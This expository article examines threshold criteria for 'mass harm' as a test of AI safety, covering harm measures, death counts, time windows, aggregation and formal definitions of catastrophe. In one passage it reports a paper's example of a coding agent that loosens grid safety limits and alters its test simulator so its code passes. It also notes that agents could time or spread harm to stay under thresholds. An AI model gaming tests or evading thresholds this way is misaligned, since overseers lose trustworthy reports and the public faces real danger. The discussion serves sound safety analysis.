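# Magnitude thresholds for mass harm and the accumulation of harms below the threshold

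## What a threshold criterion for mass harm says

A threshold criterion for mass harm is a rule for deciding whether an agent counts as friendly or benevolent. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An agent meets the criterion only if there is no situation in which it causes mass harm, meaning harm of at least some fixed size. The threshold may be a number of deaths, an amount of lost welfare (how well people's lives go) or an irreversible loss. The idea comes up mostly in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers want some assurance about a powerful system before they switch it on, but the same rule could apply to a ministry or a mining firm.

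The criterion covers every situation the agent could meet, including those that never arise, so neither average conduct nor a clean record can show whether an agent satisfies it. A dam operator who would flood a city if one particular sensor gave a false reading fails the criterion, even if the sensor works perfectly for fifty years. This strictness appeals to anyone who wants a guarantee, but it also makes the property hard to establish, since no finite number of tests covers all situations.

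### Why mass harm, and not simply harm

A ban on all harm would rule out almost every act, though it would be simpler because it needs no threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) shows this for theories built on rights. If A's right not to be killed by B is extended into a right that B do nothing that raises the probability of A's death, then B may not drive a car in the town where A lives. Human society would be impossible under such a rule, so there must be a limit somewhere. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the entry quotes, saw in 1974 that a limit fits badly with the rights tradition it is meant to rescue. In that tradition, stealing a penny or a pin already violates the owner's rights, and no harm that is certain to occur is too small to matter. Defenders of a threshold criterion deliberately depart from this tradition. They can agree that small harms are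 wrong and still hold that such harms do not disqualify an agent.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reach an even more restrictive result by counting harms that nobody can foresee. In their example, a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so that a different person is born. (They estimate that an act that shifts the timing of about 700,000 person-days has probably altered a conception.) Everything the new person does is then a consequence of the drive, including any car crashes. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Over the centuries, the drive causes hundreds or thousands of deaths, perhaps millions, and presumably prevents about as many.

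Many people believe that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits. If so, the deaths prevented cannot offset the deaths caused, and people ought to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as an objection to the moral views that lead to it. The argument is still disputed, and *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) is one published reply.

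If every remote death counts against the driver and prevented deaths do not offset the total, a trip to buy milk may exceed a threshold of several thousand deaths. Narrowing the ban from "harm" to "mass harm" is therefore not enough to keep ordinary activities permissible. The criterion must also specify which deaths count and whether lives saved reduce the total. Most people who speak of mass harm probably mean deaths that somebody could foresee, or could at least trace to the agent afterwards, but the phrase itself is not limited to those deaths.

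### At most a part of benevolence

An agent can satisfy such a ban without doing anyone any good. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives the extreme case of an agent that outputs no actions. It is easy to show that this agent conforms to a set of rules for action. (By most people's standards, though, inaction does harm when people depend on the agent, as when a hospital stops working.) Less extreme cases are more worrying. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, an agent that kills 9,999 people passes, and so does one that lies to everybody and steals from them, provided nobody loses too much.

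Moral philosophers separate constraints, which forbid doing harm, from beneficence, the duty to do good. A ban on mass harm is purely a constraint. Jilk notes that writers on AI have called the behaviour they want "friendly", "beneficial" and "safe", among other terms, each with slightly different connotations. "Safe" seems to fit this criterion best, because a benevolent agent would have to do more than avoid catastrophe. Some would even deny that a benevolent agent must always avoid causing one, since they think it right to kill 10,000 people when nothing else will save a million. The criterion therefore describes at most part of benevolence, although it may be the part that matters most when an agent is very powerful.

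### The definition that is usually missing

The formal literature on AI safety generally does not define the forbidden harm, and two papers from 2016 show how it leaves out the question.

Jilk models an agent as a system that alternates between acting and receiving a perception. The record of its actions and perceptions so far is a history, and the set G contains the "Good" histories. Jilk requires that G include the empty history and that every Good history can be followed by some action that keeps it Good, so that good conduct is always possible. An agent has the desired property, V, if after every Good history it chooses an action that leads to another Good history. This definition is precise and covers every situation, but it leaves G open. Jilk assumes that people already agree on which consequences are desirable, though he grants that this is an extremely difficult problem of its own.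 He also notes that neutral or mixed histories could be sorted into Good and Bad by "some criterion or threshold", but he does not propose one.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) is about a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. It introduces a function Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and an input D, where D can be as complex as the state of the world. The function returns TRUE if running R on D "is harmful to humans" and FALSE otherwise. The paper does not define harm further, so the function returns TRUE both for a program that breaks somebody's finger and for one that ends civilisation.

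Jilk proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it has property V. Alfonseca and colleagues proved the same for Harm(R, D). A procedure that always computed Harm(R, D) would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. These results rule out a checker that works on all programs, but they still allow proofs about a particular program, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge stressed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021).

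The proofs also don't need a definition of harm, because they work for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Defining harm as broken fingers or as dead cities gives the same theorem. This generality is a strength for a mathematician, but someone who wants to use the property to define friendliness has to define harm, because what counts as harm determines which agents pass.

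Later work has mostly kept to the same division of labour. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume a "judge function" that returns True or False for each output of an AI system. They show how to build a system that always satisfies the judge by running the judge on every output and replacing each rejected output with a harmless dummy. They write that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) deliberately avoid a definition because they regard danger as partly subjective. In their example, Alice and Bob may each consider a program safe if it damages only the other, and both may approve of another program because neither can see that it harms Eve.

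It is also hard to fill the gap with ordinary words. Jilk considers two ways of spelling out the instruction never to kill a human. A list of methods of killing will always be incomplete, and an agent that gains something from a death will find a method that is not on the list. A more abstract wording, such as a ban on being the cause of a human's death, leaves "cause" to be defined, which raises questions of responsibility and risk.

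*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is an exception because it sets out to define the bad outcome. In the paper, an agent does damage if things go worse than they would have gone with no agent deployed. A robot that knocks over a vase does damage in this sense, but nobody would call that catastrophic. The paper therefore adds a measure of degree to separate the broken vase from a disaster. Its definition still differs from a universal ban, because it rates an agent by an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. An agent that does very well in ninety-nine possible worlds and ruins the hundredth can have a good average, but it would fail a criterion that covers every situation.

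### States, acts, policies and trajectories

To state the criterion exactly, Marklund and colleagues use a few terms from the standard mathematics of sequential decisions. A state describes everything about the world at one moment that matters to the problem. An act is what the agent does at that moment. For each state and act, there is a probability of moving to each possible next state. A situation is a state together with the history that led to it. The history matters because the same act can be harmless in one context and deadly in another, which is also why Jilk judges histories rather than actions alone.

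A policy is a rule by which an agent chooses an act in every situation. The rule may involve chance, assigning a probability to each available act. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and acts that results when the agent follows its policy. (Marklund and colleagues list only the states. Including the acts shows what the agent contributed.) Because the world, and perhaps the policy, involves chance, one policy can lead to many trajectories, some harmless and some disastrous. A criterion for policies therefore has to mention probability, even if only to require that the probability of mass harm be zero.

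In this scheme, harm depends on what happens in the world. Jilk insists on distinguishing an agent's intentions, its actions and their consequences, and warns that proofs about intentions guarantee nothing about actions or consequences. For example, an agent whose planning module always selects the option labelled "harmless" may still poison a river if the label is wrong.

### The five parts of the criterion

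With these terms, one can write the criterion as a single condition:

For every situation and every unit of evaluation u, P( H(u, baseline) ≥ θ ) ≤ ε.

The criterion applies to any situation the agent could be in and any stretch of its conduct that the criterion treats as one unit. The harm done in that stretch is measured against the baseline, and the probability that this harm reaches the threshold must not exceed the risk limit. The condition has five parts, and whoever uses it has to choose all of them.

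| Part | Symbol | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measure | H | What counts as harm, and how large a given harm is |
| Threshold | θ | The size at and above which harm is mass harm |
| Unit of evaluation | u | Which stretch of conduct goes into one comparison with θ: one act, one incident, one year, or everything the agent ever does |
| Baseline | (none) | Which state of the world serves as the comparison for the result |
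| Risk limit | ε | The highest probability of mass harm that one unit may carry |

A threshold criterion for mass harm first has to specify how harm is measured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, risk analysts often use the number of people killed. Other measures of severity give different results. The criterion then has to set a definite figure, which the term "mass harm" does not supply.

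Marklund and colleagues' baseline is what would happen if no agent were deployed. Other baselines are possible, such as the state of the world just before the act, and the same deaths may count as harm under one baseline but not another.

A risk limit of zero gives the literal reading of "never causes mass harm". It also brings back the problem of the car in A's town on a larger scale, since very few acts have no chance of contributing to a disaster. The risk limit, ε, applies to the agent and is separate from the chance that an examiner misjudges the agent. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues conclude in the journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that any practical method of deciding whether a machine is harmful will have some positive error rate, however small. Anyone who relies on such a method faces that error as well as the risk that ε allows.

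The unit of evaluation is the part people most easily leave out, because everyday talk of "causing mass harm" does not specify a stretch of conduct. A per-step criterion judges each act separately, while a whole-policy criterion judges everything the agent's policy leads to, taken together. The formula covers both, and they differ only in what u stands for.

Suppose an agent runs the water supply of 50 million people. The threshold θ is 10,000 deaths, and the baseline is the water supply as it would have been if the agent had changed nothing. Over the years, the agent makes 300 decisions that save money, such as testing the water less often in one district or fitting cheaper filters in another. Each decision is certain to cause 40 deaths, so the risk limit doesn't affect the example.

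Forty deaths are 0.4% of θ, so each decision does sub-threshold harm, meaning harm too small for the criterion to forbid. Together, the 300 decisions cause 12,000 deaths, which is more than θ. The agent therefore passes the test 300 times if each decision is evaluated separately, but fails if the series is evaluated as a whole.

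## Deaths as the measure

The harms from the 300 decisions about the water supply could be added up because each was measured in deaths. A person is either dead or alive, most states register deaths, and deaths in different countries can be added together without conversion. Deaths are also recorded more completely than other losses, as in the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which a team at the University of Louvain in Belgium has kept since 1988 and which lists over 26,700 disasters since 1900. Only about 20% of its entries give a figure for economic damage (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025, *EM-DAT*).

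Totals are easier to dispute than single deaths. *The COW Typology of War*, by Sarkees, explains how the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on wars since 1816, estimates deaths. One source may report two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war. Governments understate their own losses to avoid blame, or overstate them to win sympathy. Where sources give only casualties, meaning the dead and wounded together, the project assumes three wounded for every death. If estimates for one event run from 5,000 to 15,000, it is unclear whether the event meets a threshold of 10,000. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden publishes a low, a best and a high estimate. Anyone who applies a threshold has to choose among such figures, and choosing the low one gives the agent the benefit of the doubt.

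### A week or fifty years

Killing someone brings their death forward, but a count of deaths doesn't measure by how much. An agent that shortens 10,000 lives by a week each reaches a threshold of 10,000 deaths, as does one that shortens 10,000 lives by fifty years each. The victims lose about 192 years in total in the first case and 500,000 years in the second, about 2,600 times as much.

The usual alternative is to count years of life lost:

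H = Σ (age the person would have reached − age at death)

The sum covers everyone whose death the agent caused. Nobody knows when a particular victim would otherwise have died, so in practice one uses the average number of years that people of the victim's age have left.

Counting deaths and counting years of life lost can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a harm exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 10,000 deaths is equivalent to one of 400,000 years if each victim loses 40 years. An agent that kills 9,000 small children, each with 75 years left, stays below the death threshold but exceeds the other, because the victims lose 675,000 years of life. An agent that kills 20,000 people in their eighties, each with six years left, exceeds the death threshold but stays below the other, because the victims lose 120,000 years.

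Many people would reject a measure that lets an agent kill 20,000 old people and stay below the threshold, because they regard the murder of an 85-year-old as a murder like any other. Separate life tables for each country would also make deaths count for less where people die young, though a single table for everybody removes that problem. But a plain count of deaths also gives an absurd result, since it would rank a drug that ended the lives of 10,000 dying patients an hour early with a massacre. One compromise is to count a death in full, but only if the agent brought it forward by some minimum, perhaps a month or a year. This seems closer to what most people mean by "causing a death", but it adds another cut-off to the harm measure.

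Timing also affects estimates based on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what researchers would normally expect in a period. Suppose a city usually has 400 deaths a week but has 600 during a week-long heatwave, an excess of 200. If 100 of the extra victims were so ill that they would have died within the next four weeks anyway, those weeks will have 100 fewer deaths than usual, and the excess over all five weeks will be only 100. Over 130 years, the excess among people alive at the start is zero, because all of them would have died by then without the heatwave. A longer period can therefore make the same agent look less deadly, so an excess figure needs a stated period.

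### Deaths without names

Suppose a cheaper filter raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of the 50 million people on the agent's water supply. About 500 of them will die each year because of the filter, and nobody will ever know which 500. These are statistical deaths, as opposed to identified deaths, where the victim and cause are known.

Statistical deaths belong in the harm measure, H, although there is an argument for giving them less weight. Each customer bears a tiny risk, which he or she might well accept for a lower bill, and no particular person has the complaint that a shooting victim has. However, the total is close to certain. If the risks are independent, the number of deaths has a standard deviation of about 22, so it will nearly always lie between 430 and 570. The agent can be almost as sure of killing about 500 people as if it had a list of names. A criterion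 for powerful agents can hardly leave such deaths out, since an agent with 50 million customers could kill thousands without harming anyone identifiable.

Deaths are hard to count, though. UCDP's coders accept a battle-related death only if they can verify it in some way. That rule is sensible for a war, but no death from the filter would meet it. Researchers often express the toll of a heatwave as excess mortality, which is difficult to estimate in countries that do not register deaths, and Delforge and colleagues report that EM-DAT covers heatwaves unevenly as a result. Even with good registration, forty extra deaths from one decision would not show up in the total for a population of 50 million. At a death rate of 8 per 1,000, that population has 400,000 deaths a year, and chance alone moves the total by about 630.

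### Deaths with several causes

Excess mortality also does not show who is responsible. Suppose 12,000 people drown because a dam operator opened the gates too late and a city council had allowed building on the flood plain. If either had acted properly, nobody would have died. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, both have caused mass harm if each is held responsible for all the deaths. If the deaths are divided equally between them, each is responsible for 6,000 and neither has caused mass harm. With enough contributors, equal division would put every contributor below the threshold, however many people died.

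Attributing every death in full to every contributor closes this gap, but it also attributes thousands of remote deaths to the motorist in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, whose trip to the supermarket contributes to them. A workable rule would probably count in full only the deaths that the agent could have foreseen and prevented.

Researchers who count war deaths have had the same difficulty. UCDP counts deaths by "dyad", a pair of opponents. In a codebook, it gives the example of two rebel groups that each fight the government, with 20 deaths in each dyad. These 40 deaths do not count as a conflict, but 25 deaths in fighting with a single group do. Correlates of War once counted only the deaths on the recognised state's side in colonial wars, because deaths on the other side "often went uncounted or unrecorded". According to Sarkees, the number of such wars rose significantly when the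 project began to include deaths on both sides.

### Cut-offs in use

Death thresholds vary with their purpose. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* are low because they determine which disasters go into a database. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wanted to identify global disasters. They gave one death toll that is clearly too small and one that is clearly large enough, and saw no need for a precise cut-off between them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) nevertheless cites the upper figure, 10 million deaths, as their threshold.

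*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), uses a share of the population instead. In the wording that Gizmodo quotes, an event must kill approximately a tenth of the world's people or "have a comparable impact".

Definitions of "mass killing" use at least three different death thresholds. Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, a study of genocide and political killing in the twentieth century, requires 50,000 deaths. The Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing*, a list of current cases, requires 1,000. A United States act on violent crime requires three, not counting the killer, according to the Wikipedia article *Mass shooting*.

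| Source | What the number defines | Deaths | Time window | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DAT | Disaster | 10 (or 100 people affected, or an appeal for foreign aid or a declared emergency) | None | Dead and missing people in one event in one country |
| UCDP | Active armed conflict | 25 | Calendar year | Battle-related deaths, civilians included, between one pair of opponents |
| UCDP | War | 1,000 | Calendar year | Battle-related deaths, civilians included, in one conflict |
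| Sarkees (Correlates of War) | War | 1,000 | Twelve months from the start of the war | Battle-related deaths of armed personnel on all sides, including deaths from disease |
| Early Warning Project | Mass killing | 1,000 | One year or less | Civilian members of a targeted group |
| Valentino | Mass killing | 50,000 | Five years | Noncombatant victims of intentional killing |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Global catastrophe | 10,000 is too few, 10 million is enough, and the range between is vague | None | All deaths in one catastrophe |
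| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | About a tenth of the world's population, now over 800 million people | None | All deaths from one event or process |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers the risk that an advanced AI model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident.

The cut-offs run from three deaths to more than 800 million. None was meant as a test of benevolence, so an author who uses one that way has to defend the choice. The cut-offs are also partly arbitrary. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* notes that 11 deaths and 99 people affected would serve as well as 10 and 100. It also gives the example of a village of 90 people in which lightning kills nine. EM-DAT would not list the event if the village coped with help from nearby, even though a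 tenth of the villagers had died. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the same share of the world's population for a global catastrophe. An absolute cut-off can therefore miss the ruin of a small community. Using a share instead creates a problem for large populations, since an agent could kill hundreds of millions of people and stay below a tenth of humanity.

### What the time window does

Except for the two definitions of a global catastrophe, every cut-off counts deaths only within a set period or a single event, and whether a case qualifies depends as much on that limit as on the number of deaths required. A regime that kills 9,000 noncombatants a year for twenty years kills 180,000, but never more than 45,000 in any five years, so it never meets Valentino's standard. It meets the Early Warning Project's standard in its first year if the victims belong to a targeted group.

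Researchers sometimes exclude slow killing deliberately. Correlates of War originally required an annual average of 1,000 deaths in colonial wars, which Sarkees explains was meant to leave out struggles that dragged on for years with variable losses. By that standard, a conflict that killed 900 soldiers every year for thirty years would not count as a war, despite 27,000 deaths.

Even the starting date can decide the matter. If 700 soldiers die in the last three months of one year and 700 in the first three months of the next, the fighting passes 1,000 deaths within twelve months, so Correlates of War would call it a war. UCDP goes by calendar years and would call it a minor conflict twice. (An agent that knows the window can also space its harm to fit, which is a separate problem.)

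The Early Warning Project softens the effect of its threshold by using a lower number for the end of a mass killing than for its start. A mass killing starts at 1,000 deaths within a year and ends only after three consecutive years with fewer than 100, so one that slows to 300 deaths a year still counts as ongoing. By contrast, the Correlates of War rule treats a war as over once twelve months pass with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths.

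Without a time window, the total depends on what counts as a single event. About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states*. At that rate, it would take 41 years to reach 10 million deaths, and calling them a global catastrophe would depend on treating the separate conflicts as one event. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge this difficulty. Their examples of past catastrophes include the Spanish flu, a single pandemic, and "the famines in British India", and they write that innumerable others could be added depending on how one divides up misfortunes and chronic conditions.

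### What falls below the threshold

Disaster records give some idea of how much harm a threshold leaves out. Delforge and colleagues describe a "threshold bias" in the EM-DAT database. Small disasters are more likely to go unnoticed, and the entry rule excludes many of those that are noticed. In the database, disasters with 10 to 19 deaths have a far higher combined toll than disasters with fewer than ten. This difference is misleading because one of the smaller disasters enters only if it meets another condition, such as 100 people affected.

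DesInventar, a United Nations (UN) database, compiles records from member states, broken down by local area. Its entry criteria are much lower than EM-DAT's. Because participation is voluntary and coverage is uneven, subtracting EM-DAT's totals from DesInventar's is not enough alone to show how much harm EM-DAT misses.

The UN's disaster office, then called UNISDR, made a more direct estimate from national loss databases in 85 countries and states. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) separates "extensive" losses, which are small and frequent, from "intensive" ones. A local loss report is extensive if fewer than 30 people died and the disaster destroyed fewer than 600 houses. It is intensive if it reaches either figure. UNISDR found the following division:

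| | Extensive | Intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of local loss reports | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Share of deaths | 14% | 86% |
| Share of economic loss | More than 45% | Less than 55% |

These figures support using a threshold for deaths. Fewer than one in a hundred reports are intensive, but they contain 86% of the deaths, because an average intensive report contains about 680 times as many deaths as an average extensive one. Deaths in war are also concentrated. At least 94,700 of the 244,600 people who died in organised violence in 2025 died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The figures are evidence against a threshold for economic loss, since nearly half the damage is in reports below it.

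UNISDR's dividing line uses houses as well as deaths, so a storm that kills five people and destroys 1,000 houses is intensive. A threshold of 30 deaths alone would exclude that storm, and so would miss at least 14% of deaths and at least 45% of economic loss, probably more. However, the use of local reports can make the missed share look too large. An earthquake that kills 20 people in each of 100 districts may appear as 100 extensive reports, although it is one disaster with 2,000 deaths.

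Thirty deaths is also a very low threshold for mass harm. A threshold of 10,000 would leave out at least as many of these deaths, and probably far more. Unlike a flood, an agent can also adjust its behavior to the threshold, and one that gained something from staying below it might do most of its killing there.

Small disasters may be getting deadlier. In countries with consistent data since 1990, UNISDR found that deaths in extensive disasters had risen almost fourfold. It also found a statistically significant rise in EM-DAT's figures for events with fewer than 100 deaths. Better reporting may explain part of these increases, and Delforge and colleagues cite it as the main reason for earlier upward trends in disaster data. Using only countries with consistent records reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a country can record deaths more completely over time in the same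 database. Four years later, UNISDR (2019) still had data from too few countries under a new international reporting system to analyze trends in detail.

The evidence on property supports the same conclusion as the economic figures. The UN office's 2011 report covered 21 countries and states and set its threshold at 25 deaths or 600 houses. It found that the number of damaged houses, relative to population, had risen by about 600% since the early 1990s, and that extensive losses went largely unaccounted for.

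Extensive disasters cost US$94 billion over a decade in the 85 countries and territories covered by the 2015 report. UNISDR also attributes most disaster-related illness, injury and displacement to extensive disasters. Low-income households, local communities and small businesses usually absorb the cost, so official estimates tend to omit it. Lowering the death threshold would capture only part of this harm, because a flood that ruins 500 houses and kills nobody counts as zero at any threshold.

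## Welfare loss as the measure, and whether small losses add up

A measure of lost welfare can include harms that a death count misses, such as ruined homes, injury, illness, poverty and captivity. But welfare, unlike deaths, doesn't come in units, so anyone using the measure has to choose a scale for the size of a loss and then decide whether many small losses add up to a large one.

### A scale with two fixed points

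The scale in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* starts from a designer who has preferences about how the world goes and who may or may not deploy an agent. A reward function, r, gives every state of the world a number for how much the designer likes it. Marklund and colleagues score a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its states. A discount factor, γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less:

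return = r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

The agent's performance, V, is the return that the designer can expect from deploying it.

A figure for V means little without a baseline. Researchers usually compare an agent with the best that any agent could achieve, but an agent can fall far short of that and still do good. For example, curing half of all cancers would not be a catastrophe, even if a perfect agent would cure them all.

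The worst possible result is also a poor yardstick. It is what a capable agent would bring about if it tried to do as much harm as possible, whereas the usual worry about AI is that an agent will cause great damage while pursuing some other goal. Marklund and colleagues compare this with people clearing a rainforest. The animals lose nearly everything, but they would be worse off if people set out to torture them. If a city's prospects are worth 100, its ruin 0 and the worst torment an agent could devise −10,000, then the city's ruin is only about 1% of the way from the top of the scale to the bottom.

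The paper therefore uses two other values. Baseline value, V∅, is the expected return without the agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a trajectory that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, this is a random trajectory that is statistically independent of the reward function and whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. The real world is correlated with what people want, because they build and repair houses and evolved to want the oxygen in the air. An orthogonal trajectory has no such correlation, so V⊥ is roughly the value that would remain if all those benefits disappeared.

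Performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅

This rearranges to V∅ − V ≥ η·(V∅ − V⊥), which is the familiar threshold criterion H ≥ θ. The harm, H, is the shortfall from the baseline, and the threshold, θ, is a fraction η of the distance between the two reference values. At η = 1, an agent qualifies only if its shortfall is at least that full distance. At η = 0, even the robot that knocks over a vase qualifies, and so does an agent that changes nothing, because its performance equals the baseline.

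Marklund and colleagues do not set a value for η, so anyone who applies the definition has to choose a cut-off. Because θ is a fraction, the absolute loss needed to reach that cut-off rises with the baseline. In a society that has built up a lot, an agent can do great damage before reaching η = 0.5. The definition stops working if V⊥ is as high as V∅, which the paper expects only in contrived cases.

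The paper uses the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks, to argue that a fall to V⊥ is a catastrophe. Suppose a world has a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. In the programming language Python, 12 symbols are enough to describe a trajectory that fills the cells at random. Twelve symbols are almost certainly too few to describe a city with parks, so any trajectory with a description that short will have lost the city. They are also too few to describe the city a player would hate most, such as one in which every building looks like a giant spider. V⊥ is therefore much worse than the baseline and much better than the worst case. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as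 pathological.

### The definition on a grid

A smaller example allows exact figures. The state of the world is a position on a grid of 48 by 48 cells, whose opposite edges join. One randomly chosen cell is the best, with a reward close to 1, and another is the worst, with a reward close to −1. Both effects fade with distance. By the time the agent becomes available, people have brought the position fairly near the best cell. Without the agent, they keep moving it one cell closer in four steps out of five until it arrives. The discount factor is 0.9.

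The orthogonal value is 0, since a trajectory unrelated to preferences is as likely to pass the worst cell as the best one. The baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would still make. (Nothing can score more than 10, because a reward of 1 at every step, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 10.) At η = 0.5, the cut-off is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9

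so an agent with an expected return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. At η = 0.1, the cut-off is about 7.0.

An agent that froze the position as it found it would score about 4.1, just above 3.9, and would be η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47. It would take away nothing that people already have. Nearly half of the possible harm on this scale is progress that never happens, which some people would not call harm.

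### Harm that comes late

The discount factor has a more worrying effect. Suppose an agent does no damage at first and then, from step 50 on, costs people 1 unit of reward at every step for ever. The loss is

0.9⁵⁰ ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.05

This loss is less than 1% of the baseline value of 7.8, so the agent is not even 0.01-catastrophic. If the same ruin began at the first step, the loss would be 10. If a step is a year, losing everything good fifty years from now counts as negligible under the definition with this discount factor.

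Marklund and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.9 for a toy example, and a designer who cares about the distant future can choose one closer to 1. With 0.999, a loss from step 50 on removes 95% of the largest possible total, but a loss from step 5,000 on still removes less than 1%. The definition needs a factor below 1, since otherwise the infinite sum may have no finite value. A designer could instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed period, perhaps 500 years, and ignore whatever comes afterwards. Neither method works well for an agent that buries poison in containers that outlast the period.

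### Two neighbouring definitions

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy had defined catastrophe differently, as performance below a "safety threshold", V†, somewhere between two reference points. The upper point was the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or about what people want. A humanoid robot following such a policy falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The lower point was the best expected result of a very capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human wishes.

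The paper illustrates this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes, which an incompetent agent could not have made, make a catastrophic blackout likely.

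V† is a single threshold, so it cannot show how much worse one catastrophe is than another. Marklund and colleagues abandoned the lower reference point because it depends on what a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do in a given environment, which is far from obvious. Dropping it also removes a suspicion of circularity, because a researcher who wants to show that capable agents with the wrong goals are dangerous should not define danger by what such agents do.

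*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines "η-catastrophic" differently from Marklund and colleagues. In the paper's definition, an agent's goal is η-catastrophic if pursuing it with ever greater power is guaranteed to bring expected human value down to η or less. Because this η is a level of human value, a lower η means a worse outcome, whereas in Marklund and colleagues' definition it means a milder one.

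In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 has a catastrophic goal. By the same definition, an agent that most wants the setting worth 0.4 has a 0.4-catastrophic goal, although that setting only makes a train late. Without a baseline, the label can apply to ordinary bad results.

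### A minute from each of a billion people

These definitions all assume a function that assigns a single value to each state of the world. They do not specify how that value depends on the welfare of individual people, which a threshold on welfare loss requires.

Suppose an agent changes a program so that each of its billion users wastes a minute a day. Together they lose about 1,900 years every day. After seven months, each user has lost less than four hours, but the total has reached 400,000 years. If a wasted minute counts as a minute of lost life, that total is equivalent to 10,000 deaths by the earlier conversion.

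On the simplest view, this agent has reached a threshold of 400,000 years and has caused mass harm. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) calls that view pure aggregation, which means always adding up the claims on each side and favoring the side with the larger total. Utilitarians accept it, and the philosopher Alastair Norcross has argued that even people who start from other premises end up with its conclusions about headaches and lives. Pure aggregation makes H easy to calculate, but it also makes telephone queues and badly designed forms possible mass harms, which most people who want a ban on mass harm do not have in mind.

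On the opposite view, anti-aggregation, only the individual with the most at stake counts. This makes it useless for measuring mass harm, because a massacre of 10,000 people would be no larger than a single murder, and no agent could reach a threshold above one death.

Limited aggregation lies between always adding up harms across people and never doing so. In Liao and Lim's first case, one can either save a young woman from death or spare some number of people liver spots, and it seems right to save her however large that number is. In their second, one can either save a young man from death or save some number of people from losing both legs, and it seems right to save the legs if the number is large enough. According to Alex Voorhoeve, a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it. A weaker claim passes his test if a person could permissibly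 satisfy it for herself and leave someone else's stronger claim unmet. Frances Kamm holds a similar view. If one can save either Albert's life or Betty's, and saving Betty would also cure Collin's sore throat, she thinks it unfair to Albert to choose Betty because of the sore throat.

Patrick Tomlin showed that comparing claims in this way leads to odd results. Suppose it is right to save ten people from severe impairment rather than one person from death. Now add the same number of people with a mild impairment to each group. Those added to the dying person's group count because their claims are compared with severe impairments, but those added to the other group don't because theirs are compared with a death. These equal additions can therefore reverse the decision. Norcross found that removing an option nobody was going to choose can also change the decision.

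For a threshold criterion there is a more basic obstacle. Voorhoeve's test needs a competing claim, and H has to give a size to the harm an agent did when there may be nothing on the other side. Liao and Lim's own proposal fits better, because they use a fixed line. A loss counts if it impairs something people need in order to pursue a good life at all, such as the ability to move, think or form relationships. Broken fingernails and hangovers fall below the line whatever they compete with. As a harm measure, this would give

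H = Σ Lᵢ, over every victim i whose loss Lᵢ is at least f

where f is a floor on the loss of one person. It is separate from θ, which applies to the total. With a floor of one week, the billion users who each lose four hours contribute nothing.

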